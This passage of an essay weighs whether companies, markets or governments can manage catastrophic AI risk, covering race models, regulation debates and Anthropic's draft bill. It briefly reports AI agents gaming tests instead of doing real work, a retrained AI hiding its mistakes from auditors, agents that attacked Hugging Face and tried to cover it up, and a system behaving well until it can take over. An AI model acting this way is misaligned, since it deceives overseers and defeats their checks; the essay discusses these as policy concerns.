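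To give American companies room to slow down, Amodei wants the government to keep advanced chips from China, stop smuggling, and prevent unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. He believes these measures could significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, calls this contradictory because Amodei asks for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. His criticism appears in *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's version of a Global Times report.

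The two aims are logically consistent, since a country can seek an agreement and also prepare for its failure. In practice, pursuing one may make the other harder to achieve. In the second row of the table, China would pace only if it expected the United States to do the same, and an openly declared plan to extend the American lead makes that harder to believe. The plan might also fail to extend the lead. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that China has kept narrowing the gap despite export controls, can rent American chips through data centres in Southeast Asia, and could retaliate by restricting rare earths.

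A 14-day wait would risk little of any lead. A delay of many years would almost certainly need China's agreement, as Lifland accepts, and each government would want proof that the other was keeping its word. Embedded evaluators could provide that proof among American companies, but neither government has yet agreed to let the other's inspectors into its laboratories. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could alert each government to accidents in the other country, but it would not reveal how fast either was developing AI.

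## How much safety will companies provide for their own reasons?

Until governments can check each other's AI laboratories, people's safety will depend heavily on how careful companies choose to be. Those who trust the private sector expect companies to be very careful, because unsafe AI is bad for business. The complacency claim is that nobody who took extinction seriously would rely on that incentive. This is partly right, because companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent some AI disasters but only weak ones to prevent others.

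### The case for markets

Zuckerberg's main argument for self-regulation was that customers won't want agents that ignore their instructions. Nicholas Decker takes this argument further than most in *AI Alignment is the Default*. "An aligned AI is simply a capable one," he writes. He argues that training a model to write working code and training it not to kill people both mean getting it to pursue its developers' goals. He expects alignment to resemble aviation safety, where engineers have no grand theory of crashes but test their designs, add backups and repair faults as they find them.

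Companies also fear for their reputations. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it quickly learned from users to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen thinks this failure encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to develop ways of preventing such behaviour. He calls the result "market-supplied safety", and sees a lot of it in aviation. He once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline which single change they would make if they could do anything. They said they would turn passenger seats to face backwards, which would be very slightly safer but unpopular with passengers, who hate it. If that is the best improvement left, airlines must already be very careful. But the example also means that airlines provide only as much safety as their customers want.

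AI companies need to keep their researchers too, and some researchers will leave a company they consider reckless. According to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), one quit Anthropic in September 2026, warning that frontier companies were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. Anthropic and OpenAI were then preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors pay for future profits, so if they expect a disaster in ten years, the share price should fall today, and executives who own shares would lose money immediately. Extinction would also kill the owners and their families, which is a simpler reason for them to be careful.

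Competition can strengthen these incentives. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms that build products on one provider's language model. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency that trains its chatbot to avoid such mistakes lowers its costs and takes business from its rivals. As a result, competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. The provider may spend too little, because its fees bring in only part of the value its safety work creates. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes.

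### The training method that made chatbots sell

The best example of commercially valuable alignment work is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict text, including text that is abusive or false. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then use trial and error to train the first to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano, who started working on RLHF at OpenAI in 2017, saw it as a basic solution that researchers should try before tackling harder alignment problems. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

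Christiano doubts that RLHF deserves much of the credit for ChatGPT's success. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he argued that ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. He thought it succeeded because its underlying model had improved and it was easy for anyone to use. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where they were debating, replied that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference from earlier models. He later pointed to Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which he considered too badly behaved to be a viable product. Sydney apparently did not use RLHF, though this is a guess about how Microsoft trained it.

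If Habryka is right, RLHF is good evidence that companies will pay for alignment. But it also supports the objection that alignment work speeds up the technology it is meant to make safe. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that well-behaved chatbots attracted customers and investors and helped to start a race towards superintelligence. Armies and criminals can adapt the same methods to build models without the safeguards. He believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he hopes he is wrong.

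Habryka and Christiano tried to estimate this effect. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that this was only 2–5% of all investment in AI, on Habryka's own broad definition, and might bring artificial general intelligence forward by a week or two. Habryka thought this money would speed up AI three to five times as much as the average investment. Even five times Christiano's upper figure is only ten weeks. But both men were guessing, and Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

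RLHF trains a model to give answers that people approve of, which is what both customers and safety researchers want when people can judge the answers well. But if people can't tell whether an answer is right, the model may learn to give answers that only look right, and a company has little commercial reason to fix a fault its customers can't see.

### Losses too large for a company to bear

Some AI disasters could cause far more harm than any company could pay for. The policy analyst Dean Ball opposes giving the government sole power to block AI models, but he writes in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (2026) that markets and lawsuits often do little to reduce catastrophic risks. In *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, Baker (2026) quotes Ball's example of someone using one of Anthropic's models for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was worth about $800 billion at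 the time, so it would go bankrupt long before paying for the damage. Ball concludes that such a company has little incentive to prevent the attack. Baker replies that it has a large incentive, though a smaller one than society needs.

Suppose the chance of such an attack is 1%. The expected harm is 1% of $5 trillion, so society should be willing to pay up to $50 billion to remove the risk. The company can lose at most its entire value of $800 billion, so its expected loss is at most $8 billion. Baker would put that loss lower, because much of a company's value is goodwill, which would disappear before the claims reached $800 billion.

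The difference in spending may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the first safety measures usually achieve the most. Suppose each $2 billion spent on safety makes the attack ten times less likely. A company that counted only its own losses would spend about $1.9 billion and reduce the chance to 0.11%. The best amount for society would be about $3.5 billion, which would reduce the chance to 0.017%. The company would spend more than half that amount but leave the risk about six times higher.

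The company would bear a far smaller share of the loss from extinction. At the $10 million that US agencies assign to a life, a 1% risk of death for 340 million Americans is an expected loss of $34 trillion. The company's expected loss is still at most $8 billion, about 1/4,000 of that. Counting the rest of the world and future generations would make its share even smaller.

An owner's wish to stay alive gives them a reason to care about safety, but perhaps not a strong enough one. Suppose a chief executive owns $10 billion of shares and values their own life at the same amount, a thousand times the official figure. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100 million to them. If launching a model early carried that risk but raised the share price by 5%, they would gain $500 million, so on these figures they should launch. They may be more cautious than this suggests, because another $500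 million may make little difference to a billionaire's life. But fame, rivalry or a sincere hope of curing diseases could tempt them to take the risk even if money did not.

Share prices also reflect the risk of extinction poorly. An investor who expected extinction couldn't profit by betting against the company, because nobody would be alive to pay or collect. Prices therefore mostly reflect the futures in which people survive. Semafor's column satirised this with mock warnings to investors, including one that the collapse of civilisation was an acceptable consequence of pursuing the company's mission.

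Some evidence suggests that companies neglect the largest risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. Fewer said it should have "much more" priority when the examples of safety research included smaller, more frequent accidents, such as biased decisions by AI. The question's wording could also explain the difference, and the survey measured experts' opinions, not companies' spending.

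### Why people may build what they fear

In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace argues that people who care about humanity could still knowingly use or build dangerous AI. In one of her examples, a person can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. They believe such AI systems are gradually taking power from humanity, but they choose the AI because their own case would add very little to the problem.

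In the other, someone is about to deploy the largest model ever built and thinks there is a 1% chance it will threaten humanity. If they value humanity's future at ten times their own career, a 1% chance of losing it is as bad to them as losing a tenth of their career. Calling off the project would damage their career more than that, so they go ahead. Many people would be appalled that anyone valued humanity so little, but Grace's argument holds even if only a few people in the right jobs do.

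Firms can face the same problem as the person choosing a lawyer. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert computing power from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the real problem. Prices limit this diversion to some extent. When agents do less useful work, firms need fewer employees and wages fall, which makes additional useful AI work more profitable. The agents care partly about profit, so they have a reason to return to useful work.

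But the more the agents divert, the greater the chance of a loss that hits the whole economy, and each firm treats that chance as beyond its control. The loss would reduce profits but not the agents' test scores, so the risk of it makes cheating relatively more attractive. In Pinter's basic model, firms can therefore invest too much in AI, and they would all gain if each moved a little of that money into checking what its agents do. Pinter asked leading AI models for realistic numbers, and their answers implied little diversion so far, but nobody has measured it.

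A person may also reason that if they refuse to build a dangerous system, somebody else will. The economist James Miller, who wrote a free-market textbook, thinks this can excuse a worried researcher for staying in the job, because the company could hire a replacement. The excuse is weaker for the head of a leading company, who can redirect thousands of people and billions of dollars.

Miller argues that AI removes the conditions for Coasean bargaining, economists' standard answer to problems like these, named after the economist Ronald Coase. If a bakery's noise keeps its neighbours awake, they can pay it to be quieter, or it can compensate them. This can work without a regulator when few people are involved and everyone knows their rights. Air pollution affects too many people for a bakery to negotiate with each of them, but a city government can set limits. No single government can set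 limits on a worldwide harm, and politicians have little reason to act on one that is decades away. People also disagree about whether the harm from AI will happen.

Everyone on Earth could in principle pay $100 each to buy an $800 billion company and shut it down, but most people would wait for others to pay, and a rival could quickly hire the staff. People not yet born could not contribute. If the harm was extinction, the company could not compensate anyone afterwards.

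Miller suggests letting AI companies agree among themselves to slow down, which competition law normally restricts. He admits that this could make them dangerously powerful. Like rival countries in a prisoner's dilemma, each company would also be tempted to break the agreement.

### A race between teams that fear disaster

Companies could skimp on safety even if they bore the full loss from a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

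Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose none of the n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. They then all choose the same level of safety, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(e × n), so the teams choose that level, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

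The other cases use longer formulas. The table gives the risk of disaster when μ is 2, which means the difference in skill between two teams can be up to twice as important as abandoning every precaution:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
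| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. In a crowded race, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting precautions. Greater enmity always increases the danger, because teams have more reason to stop a rival from winning. Surprisingly, information about teams' positions in the race increases it too. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to skimp on precautions, while a team that doesn't know its position has to allow for the possibility that it is far ahead, in which case skimping would only add danger.

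However, extra teams can make the race safer if skill is important enough and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. When skill and enmity both matter little, the race can also be safer if teams know everyone's capabilities rather than only their own.

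The model helps explain why Decker prefers one dominant AI company to several competing ones, since a company with no close rival can delay a release with less risk of being overtaken. But a single company would hold a great deal of power. Secrecy might help in the model, but Armstrong and colleagues note that it can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. In 2013, they thought AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities. Companies now release AI models that outsiders test and rank, so the last column is probably closer to the truth today.

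The model may overstate the danger of the race because of two assumptions. It assumes that every precaution puts a company at a disadvantage, but RLHF may have helped OpenAI sell its product. It also assumes that the winner takes the whole prize, but several AI companies now earn money at once. The first assumption becomes more realistic if safety work stops improving products, and the second if the company that reaches superintelligence first gains a lasting advantage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies already face a choice between speed and safety, because one that delays a model for more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival.

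### When markets would be enough

Markets can deal with a danger when the harm appears early, people can recover from it, they can trace it to a company, and the company can pay for it. If even one of these conditions fails, companies can have far too little incentive to be careful. People disagree about whether AI's worst dangers meet each condition, and someone who thinks they meet all four can trust companies without ignoring existential risk.

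Harm might not appear early if a misaligned model could pass for a safe one. Decker expects companies to catch bad behaviour by testing models and by having AI systems monitor each other. A reader replied that when developers train a model to behave well, they cannot tell whether they have changed its goals or only taught it how people expect it to behave. Suppose a company's AI bookkeeper hides its mistakes, and the company retrains it until auditors find no more. It may have become honest, or it may only have become better at hiding mistakes. Customers would be equally pleased in both cases, so paying to find out which had happened would raise the company's costs without giving it anything more to sell. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried and failed to hide what they had done. That is some evidence that people can catch misaligned systems, but nobody can count the systems that hide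 their behaviour successfully.

Whether society can recover from AI failures depends on how much damage they do before people learn to control AI. Those who expect AI to change society slowly think small failures will come first and companies will learn from them, as airlines did. Others fear that a capable system would behave well until it could take over. A more reliable model is not necessarily safer overall, because if it is also more capable, it can do more harm when it fails. If failures became ten times rarer but a hundred times more harmful, the expected harm would be ten times greater. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model to date and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

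Harm is easy to trace if one company's agent breaks into another company's computers. It would be much harder to trace if a terrorist designed a virus with a modified model that drew on several companies' research, or if millions of people gradually gave up power by hiring AI lawyers. Concern for reputation can also make harm harder to trace, because it discourages companies from disclosing misuse. Takshashila Institution's *AI Safety is a Market Failure* (2025) argues that a company that reports misuse may lose value and attract regulators, while rivals that say nothing go unpunished.

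Whether a company could pay for the worst AI disaster depends on how much damage it would do. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion, according to Lawfare. A company worth $800 billion might be able to pay for damage on the scale of the hurricane, but not the pandemic. Anyone who fears an AI disaster as costly as the pandemic needs a way to make companies care about losses they could never repay, such as compulsory insurance or a fund that the whole industry pays into.

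## Can someone distrust government regulation and still take existential risk seriously?

Companies have too little incentive to prevent the worst AI disasters, but that supports government control only if governments have better incentives. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that they do. He accepts that people could misuse AI, that AI systems could act against human interests, and that competition may push companies to move too fast, but he thinks government involvement would probably make the most dangerous parts of AI worse.

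### Tabarrok's argument

Like Shulman, Tabarrok expects governments to neglect the risk of extinction, because nearly all the harm would fall outside any one country and after current politicians leave office. As evidence, he cites public debt, which leaves trillions of dollars of costs to future generations, and climate change, where governments spend billions subsidising fossil fuels while neglecting remedies such as a carbon tax.

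He also argues that governments want dangerous AI for themselves. Whatever rules they impose on companies, they will use AI in their armies to keep up with rival states, and in policing and propaganda. His main example is nuclear technology. Governments raced one another to build the most dangerous weapons in history while cracking down on civilian nuclear power, though regulation was not the only cause of that industry's troubles. If AI followed the same path, regulation would slow AI as a whole but favour its worst uses over its best, the opposite of what supporters of differential technological development want.

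His third premise is that well-organised groups get the rules they want. When Altman testified to a Senate committee in May 2023, senators asked about royalties for local news media and for the country singer Garth Brooks. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning that superhuman AI might be the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested Altman may have been thinking of jobs.

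Safety advocates could answer that they are trying to change what governments care about. Tabarrok replies that even very successful advocacy can end up serving other interests. American environmentalists fought for the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. According to Tabarrok, it has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, and for highways but not for high-speed rail. Shell can also afford the paperwork more easily than a clean-energy start-up can. The law now gets in the way of replacing fossil fuels, and he warns that many AI safety proposals would have governments issue permits in a similar way.

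This argument doesn't assume that extinction is unlikely. Someone could accept every premise, put the risk at 10%, and conclude that a licensing agency would raise it. This refutes the complacency claim if the claim means that trusting companies is logically inconsistent with taking existential risk seriously. Whether Tabarrok is right about governments is a separate question.

### What his critics said

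In a forum discussion of *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a reader asked why anyone who thinks governments neglect the future would entrust the future to firms that care about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that firms look further ahead than politicians because the price of an asset reflects its future earnings. A farmer about to retire could exhaust the soil in the last season, but the farm would then sell for less, whereas a politician about to leave office has nothing to sell. But asset prices reflect the risk of extinction poorly, so firms are better at planning ahead mainly for smaller disasters.

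Another reader, tlevin, said that Tabarrok had shown only that governments will regulate AI badly by default. It doesn't follow that campaigning for a specific, well-designed rule does harm. tlevin thinks some rules have worked well, including the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-depleting CFCs.

The ban on CFCs is good evidence against Tabarrok's first premise. The damage was worldwide and would have lasted for decades, which is the kind of harm he expects governments to ignore, yet in 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase the chemicals out. The ban provides little evidence about his second premise, because manufacturers found substitutes and no country needed CFCs to keep up with a rival's army.

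Tabarrok answered that the environmentalists behind NEPA also got the specific powers they asked for. He added that campaigning for one good rule spreads a fear of AI that other people can use to support bad ones. tlevin replied that Tabarrok would still have to show that AI rules were likely to resemble NEPA more than the successes. He also said that other people will push for bad rules whether or not safety advocates stay silent. Neither tried to count the successes and failures, so their exchange doesn't settle how often good rules go wrong.

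David Mathers questioned the premise about weapons. He argued that a government can leave companies unregulated and still spend heavily on military AI, so military AI is no reason to avoid regulating companies. He added that companies do much of the basic research, so rules that slow their frontier models will slow military AI too, even if nobody intends it. His reply is strong as long as armies depend on commercial models.

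Daniel Kokotajlo complained that Tabarrok had not engaged with the people he was criticising, who know that regulation often misfires but want to try it because they think a world without it is "even more doomed". Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, distrusted this reasoning. He thought rules strict enough to satisfy people who put the risk above 80% might themselves cause an existential catastrophe, either through totalitarian government or because governments turned out to be worse than companies at alignment.

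Whether strict regulation lowers the total risk can depend on how high someone thinks the risk from AI is to begin with. Suppose, as an invented example, that regulation would halve the risk from AI but add an 8% risk of permanent dictatorship. For someone who puts the AI risk at 80% without regulation, the total falls to 48%. For someone who puts it at 10%, the total rises to 13%. These two people could agree about everything the regulation would do and still vote differently, because it lowers the total only if the starting risk is above 16%.

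However, the eight points depend on the rule. At a minimum, Kokotajlo wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could build AGI in secret. That would give a government little new power, and Kokotajlo thought some rules would make totalitarianism less likely. Distrust of regulators can even be a reason to favour a pause. Kokotajlo thought some of the more detailed proposals were better, but saw the appeal of a simple pause, because companies can corrupt complicated rules more easily.

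### How rules could add to the danger

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* consists of four short stories, two of them about an imaginary agency whose approval AI models need. In one, an engineer on a company's safety team suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities. Her manager makes her work instead on the model's trouble recognising people with facial tattoos and piercings, because the agency's outdated rules cover that. In the other, researchers can't get computing power for a harmless safety experiment, while defence contractors get plenty because the forms suit them and they already know the officials.

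In the third story, a hit film about an AI catastrophe frightens the United States into banning nearly all AI research. Within four years, the research has moved to countries that care less about safety. In the last story, a licensing law forbids powerful models that anyone can download, and three companies end up making more than half of everything manufactured in America.

The stories are illustrations, though their author expects more than one of these patterns to appear if heavy regulation passes. Some of the stories exclude each other, since the ban in the third shuts down the companies that grow rich in the fourth. They are good objections to an agency that has to approve every model or every large use of computing power, but much weaker objections to a duty to publish test results.

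The economist John Cochrane makes a broader case against regulating before any harm appears. He argues that nobody foresaw the most important social effects of new technologies, from the printing press to the internet, so regulators would have tried to prevent the wrong things. He also thinks industries can bend regulators to their own purposes, and that rules about what AI may tell people could become censorship. He would rely on competition and the rule of law to deal with problems as they arise. This is reasonable advice about jobs or political advertising, where people can see the harm and respond to it. But it assumes they will have time to respond, which people who fear extinction doubt. Cochrane writes mostly about democracy and the economy, so the complacency claim may well fit him.

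It fits the economist James Broughel less well. In *Rules for Robots*, he is also wary of regulators who act before they understand the problem, and he praises companies' efforts to regulate themselves. But he writes that existential risks deserve careful evaluation and will probably need more aggressive remedies than AI's everyday harms.

### Accepting the danger but opposing the bills

A distrust of government that rejects every possible law is hard to tell apart from complacency. Salib (2025) is sceptical of most AI regulation, but in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* he complained about writers who agree that AI could kill thousands or millions of people, and that this danger calls for targeted laws, yet oppose every such law a legislature considers. He named Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, all of whom he admires.

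Frazier's main example was New York's RAISE Act, as it stood in June 2025. That version required developers that spend at least $100 million on training to publish a safety plan and take appropriate precautions against disasters that kill more than 100 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The state's attorney general could sue those that failed to do so for $10 million to $30 million. Frazier objected that the penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, that the attorney general had limited resources, that words such as "unreasonable" were vague, and that there might be too few auditors.

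Salib thought these criticisms were partly right but would apply to almost any law, since all laws contain some vague words and all regulators have limited resources. The bill also left companies free to choose their own precautions, so it was a light burden by the critics' own standards. He thought it made little sense to wait for a better federal law, because the Trump administration opposed AI safety regulation and Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

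Events have partly supported him. New York enacted a version of the RAISE Act, and Congress has still not passed a federal AI safety law. But within weeks of his article, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ball was also a poor example of someone who opposes every bill. He fought SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but praised its successor, SB 53, for its "respect for technical reality", as AI News reported in *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking With Tech Opposition*.

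Salib's complaint, a version of the political reading of the complacency claim, is that these critics' objections help people who want no rules at all, whatever the critics intend. Ball's support for SB 53 shows that a critic can avoid this by naming a law they would accept, but Salib has good reason to worry about critics who never do.

Salib also provides some evidence for Tabarrok's view. Mathers had argued that governments could take AI risk seriously, since the Biden administration wanted Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, in a senior safety post. But one of Trump's first acts in 2025 was to rescind Biden's executive order on AI, which shows that safety policy can disappear after an election if it depends on who is president.

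### Anthropic's draft bill and regulatory capture

Economists have long made Tabarrok's point about organised groups. In 1971 George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. A rule may be worth millions to each company in an industry while costing each customer only a few dollars, so the companies lobby for it and the customers hardly notice. One of Stigler's examples was the board that controlled American airline routes, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

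People who want AI regulation also worry about regulatory capture. Kokotajlo once thought it was the most likely outcome, and feared a "selective pause" that would exempt the big companies that most needed to stop.

An AI company could capture regulation by obtaining strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or weak rules that replace stronger ones. Anthropic has faced both accusations. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would say the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and critics called it too weak.

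The evidence for the first accusation is weak. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers that use very large amounts of computing power and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Such rules cost the largest companies most. Anthropic also supports a Massachusetts safety bill whose AI provisions OpenAI opposes, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. A company can gain from a rule that hurts its closest rival more, but the disagreement over the bill at least shows that the industry is not acting together.

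The second accusation has more behind it. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explained. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. In several ways the draft was weaker than what Anthropic had recommended four months earlier:

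| | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Published standards, and possibly licences | Evaluators register and certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | A choice of methods, including orders from an agency | Only a federal court can do it, at the Commerce Department's request |
| State laws | Stay in force unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
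| Updating the rules | An agency reviews who is covered every year and may have wider powers | Only Congress can set stronger standards |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found some good provisions in Anthropic's draft bill, for example on companies' security. But the FRONTIER Act, the main safety bill already before Congress, was stronger on evaluators and on blocking models. Anthropic's draft would require a court to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public, but not how leaving it in use might cause harm. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than under existing law.

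Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI preferred the FRONTIER Act, but suggested that even someone who takes safety seriously might weaken the government's emergency powers if they expected a president to abuse them. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes Bullock at length but thinks Anthropic put its own interests ahead of safety.

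Anthropic had reason to be afraid. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) noted that the June order came a day after Amodei published an essay on AI policy. The timing makes Tabarrok's distrust of government easier to understand, though it doesn't prove retaliation.

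Fear of a hostile president explains only part of the draft, though. It is a good reason to make the Commerce Department go to court, but a poor reason to stop state courts from suspending a dangerous model, because presidents don't control state courts. Nor does it justify letting evaluators certify themselves, which Bullock thought would lead them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. These provisions would benefit Anthropic and its main competitors, as Stigler's theory predicts. Anthropic is not alone in this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* found that OpenAI's proposal described how to override state laws in far more detail than how to measure danger.

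If this was an attempt at capture, it has so far failed. Within days, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In November, Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, published a summary of changes that would preserve stronger state laws.

Capture is easiest when voters aren't paying attention, and they now are. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an exit poll from the November elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That weakens Tabarrok's view that politicians have no reason to care about AI. But voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). People often object to data centres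 because of their electricity and water use, so these measures could also be an example of what Tabarrok warned about, with alarm over AI producing rules that do little about extinction.

### Would a state-run project be safer?

Some people want the US government to go beyond regulation and build AGI itself, as it built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. A single national project could end the race between American companies, and officials could delay a model without losing customers to a rival. But such a project would remove the protection that Mathers pointed to, because the government would no longer depend on companies for its most powerful AI.

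Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes other dangers of a state-run AGI project. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman did not learn of it while he was vice president. A secret AGI project could be more dangerous, because AGI could do much of the work of soldiers, police and propagandists, and a leader who no longer needed their cooperation could seize power more easily. Other countries would also have a strong incentive to build their own AGI, since they would have no share in the American one. A permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe, so someone can oppose a state-run project because they take existential risk seriously.

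Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* also warns about dictatorship, but proposes that countries form a joint project with a monopoly on AGI. Bostrom thinks such projects would take too long to set up and would struggle to keep their research secret.

Bostrom's alternative, Open Global Investment, leaves development to companies but lets people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. A single country's holding might be limited to 20%. The United States would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreign owners to sell. It would still set safety standards, and could block a product or stop work on more advanced models. Because AI might advance faster than anyone can write regulations, Bostrom suggests placing officials inside the companies. He hopes that the company and the government would keep each other from taking too much power,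 and that countries with a share of the profits would be less eager to race.

Bostrom also claims that this would be fairer than a national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it, and the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for ownership of the world's shares today is 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and it depends on AGI companies being as widely owned as other companies, although founders and early investors hold large stakes in several AGI companies.

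*Open Global Investment*, an online summary of the debate over Bostrom's idea, describes the main objections. One is that foreigners might not believe America's promises. The June order against Anthropic, which cut off foreign users, won't have reassured them. Wei Dai objects that the plan would reward founders and early investors for increasing existential risk. Bostrom replied that it would be wrong to punish people afterwards for following the incentives society gave them, though governments could tax very large gains more heavily. Critics also pointed out that the plan does nothing to bring about a pause, and Bostrom agrees that a pause would need a different proposal.

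The plan doesn't solve the race between companies either. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several. If there are several, a company that stops to improve safety may lose to one that doesn't. If there is only one, the government has to suppress its competitors, and customers can no longer punish the company by going elsewhere.

Bostrom's plan relies on the government to set the safety rules, which Tabarrok expects governments to do badly. The plan therefore supports keeping AGI in private hands, but not leaving safety to the market. The practical reading of the complacency claim, that relying on markets makes a catastrophe more likely, is still open. Tabarrok is right that its supporters have to compare companies with real governments, but his examples, the nuclear arms race and NEPA, are evidence of how governments behave and don't show how careful companies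 would be without regulation.

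## Can liability, insurance and private auditing cover harms no company could pay for?

People who share Tabarrok's distrust of regulators can still try to change companies' incentives. Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, insurers can charge it more for taking risks, and private auditors can inspect its models. All three already do this for ordinary accidents. It is less clear that they can restrain a company whose mistakes might cost far more than the company is worth.

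### Making companies pay

Tort law lets people sue over most kinds of harm other than a broken contract. A company that must pay for accidents its AI causes has a reason to test the AI, just as a driver who must pay for injuring a pedestrian has a reason to slow down. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil said liability's main advantage is that governments don't need to know which precautions work. AI companies know more about their systems than Congress does, so Weil would make them bear the risk and let them work out how to reduce it.

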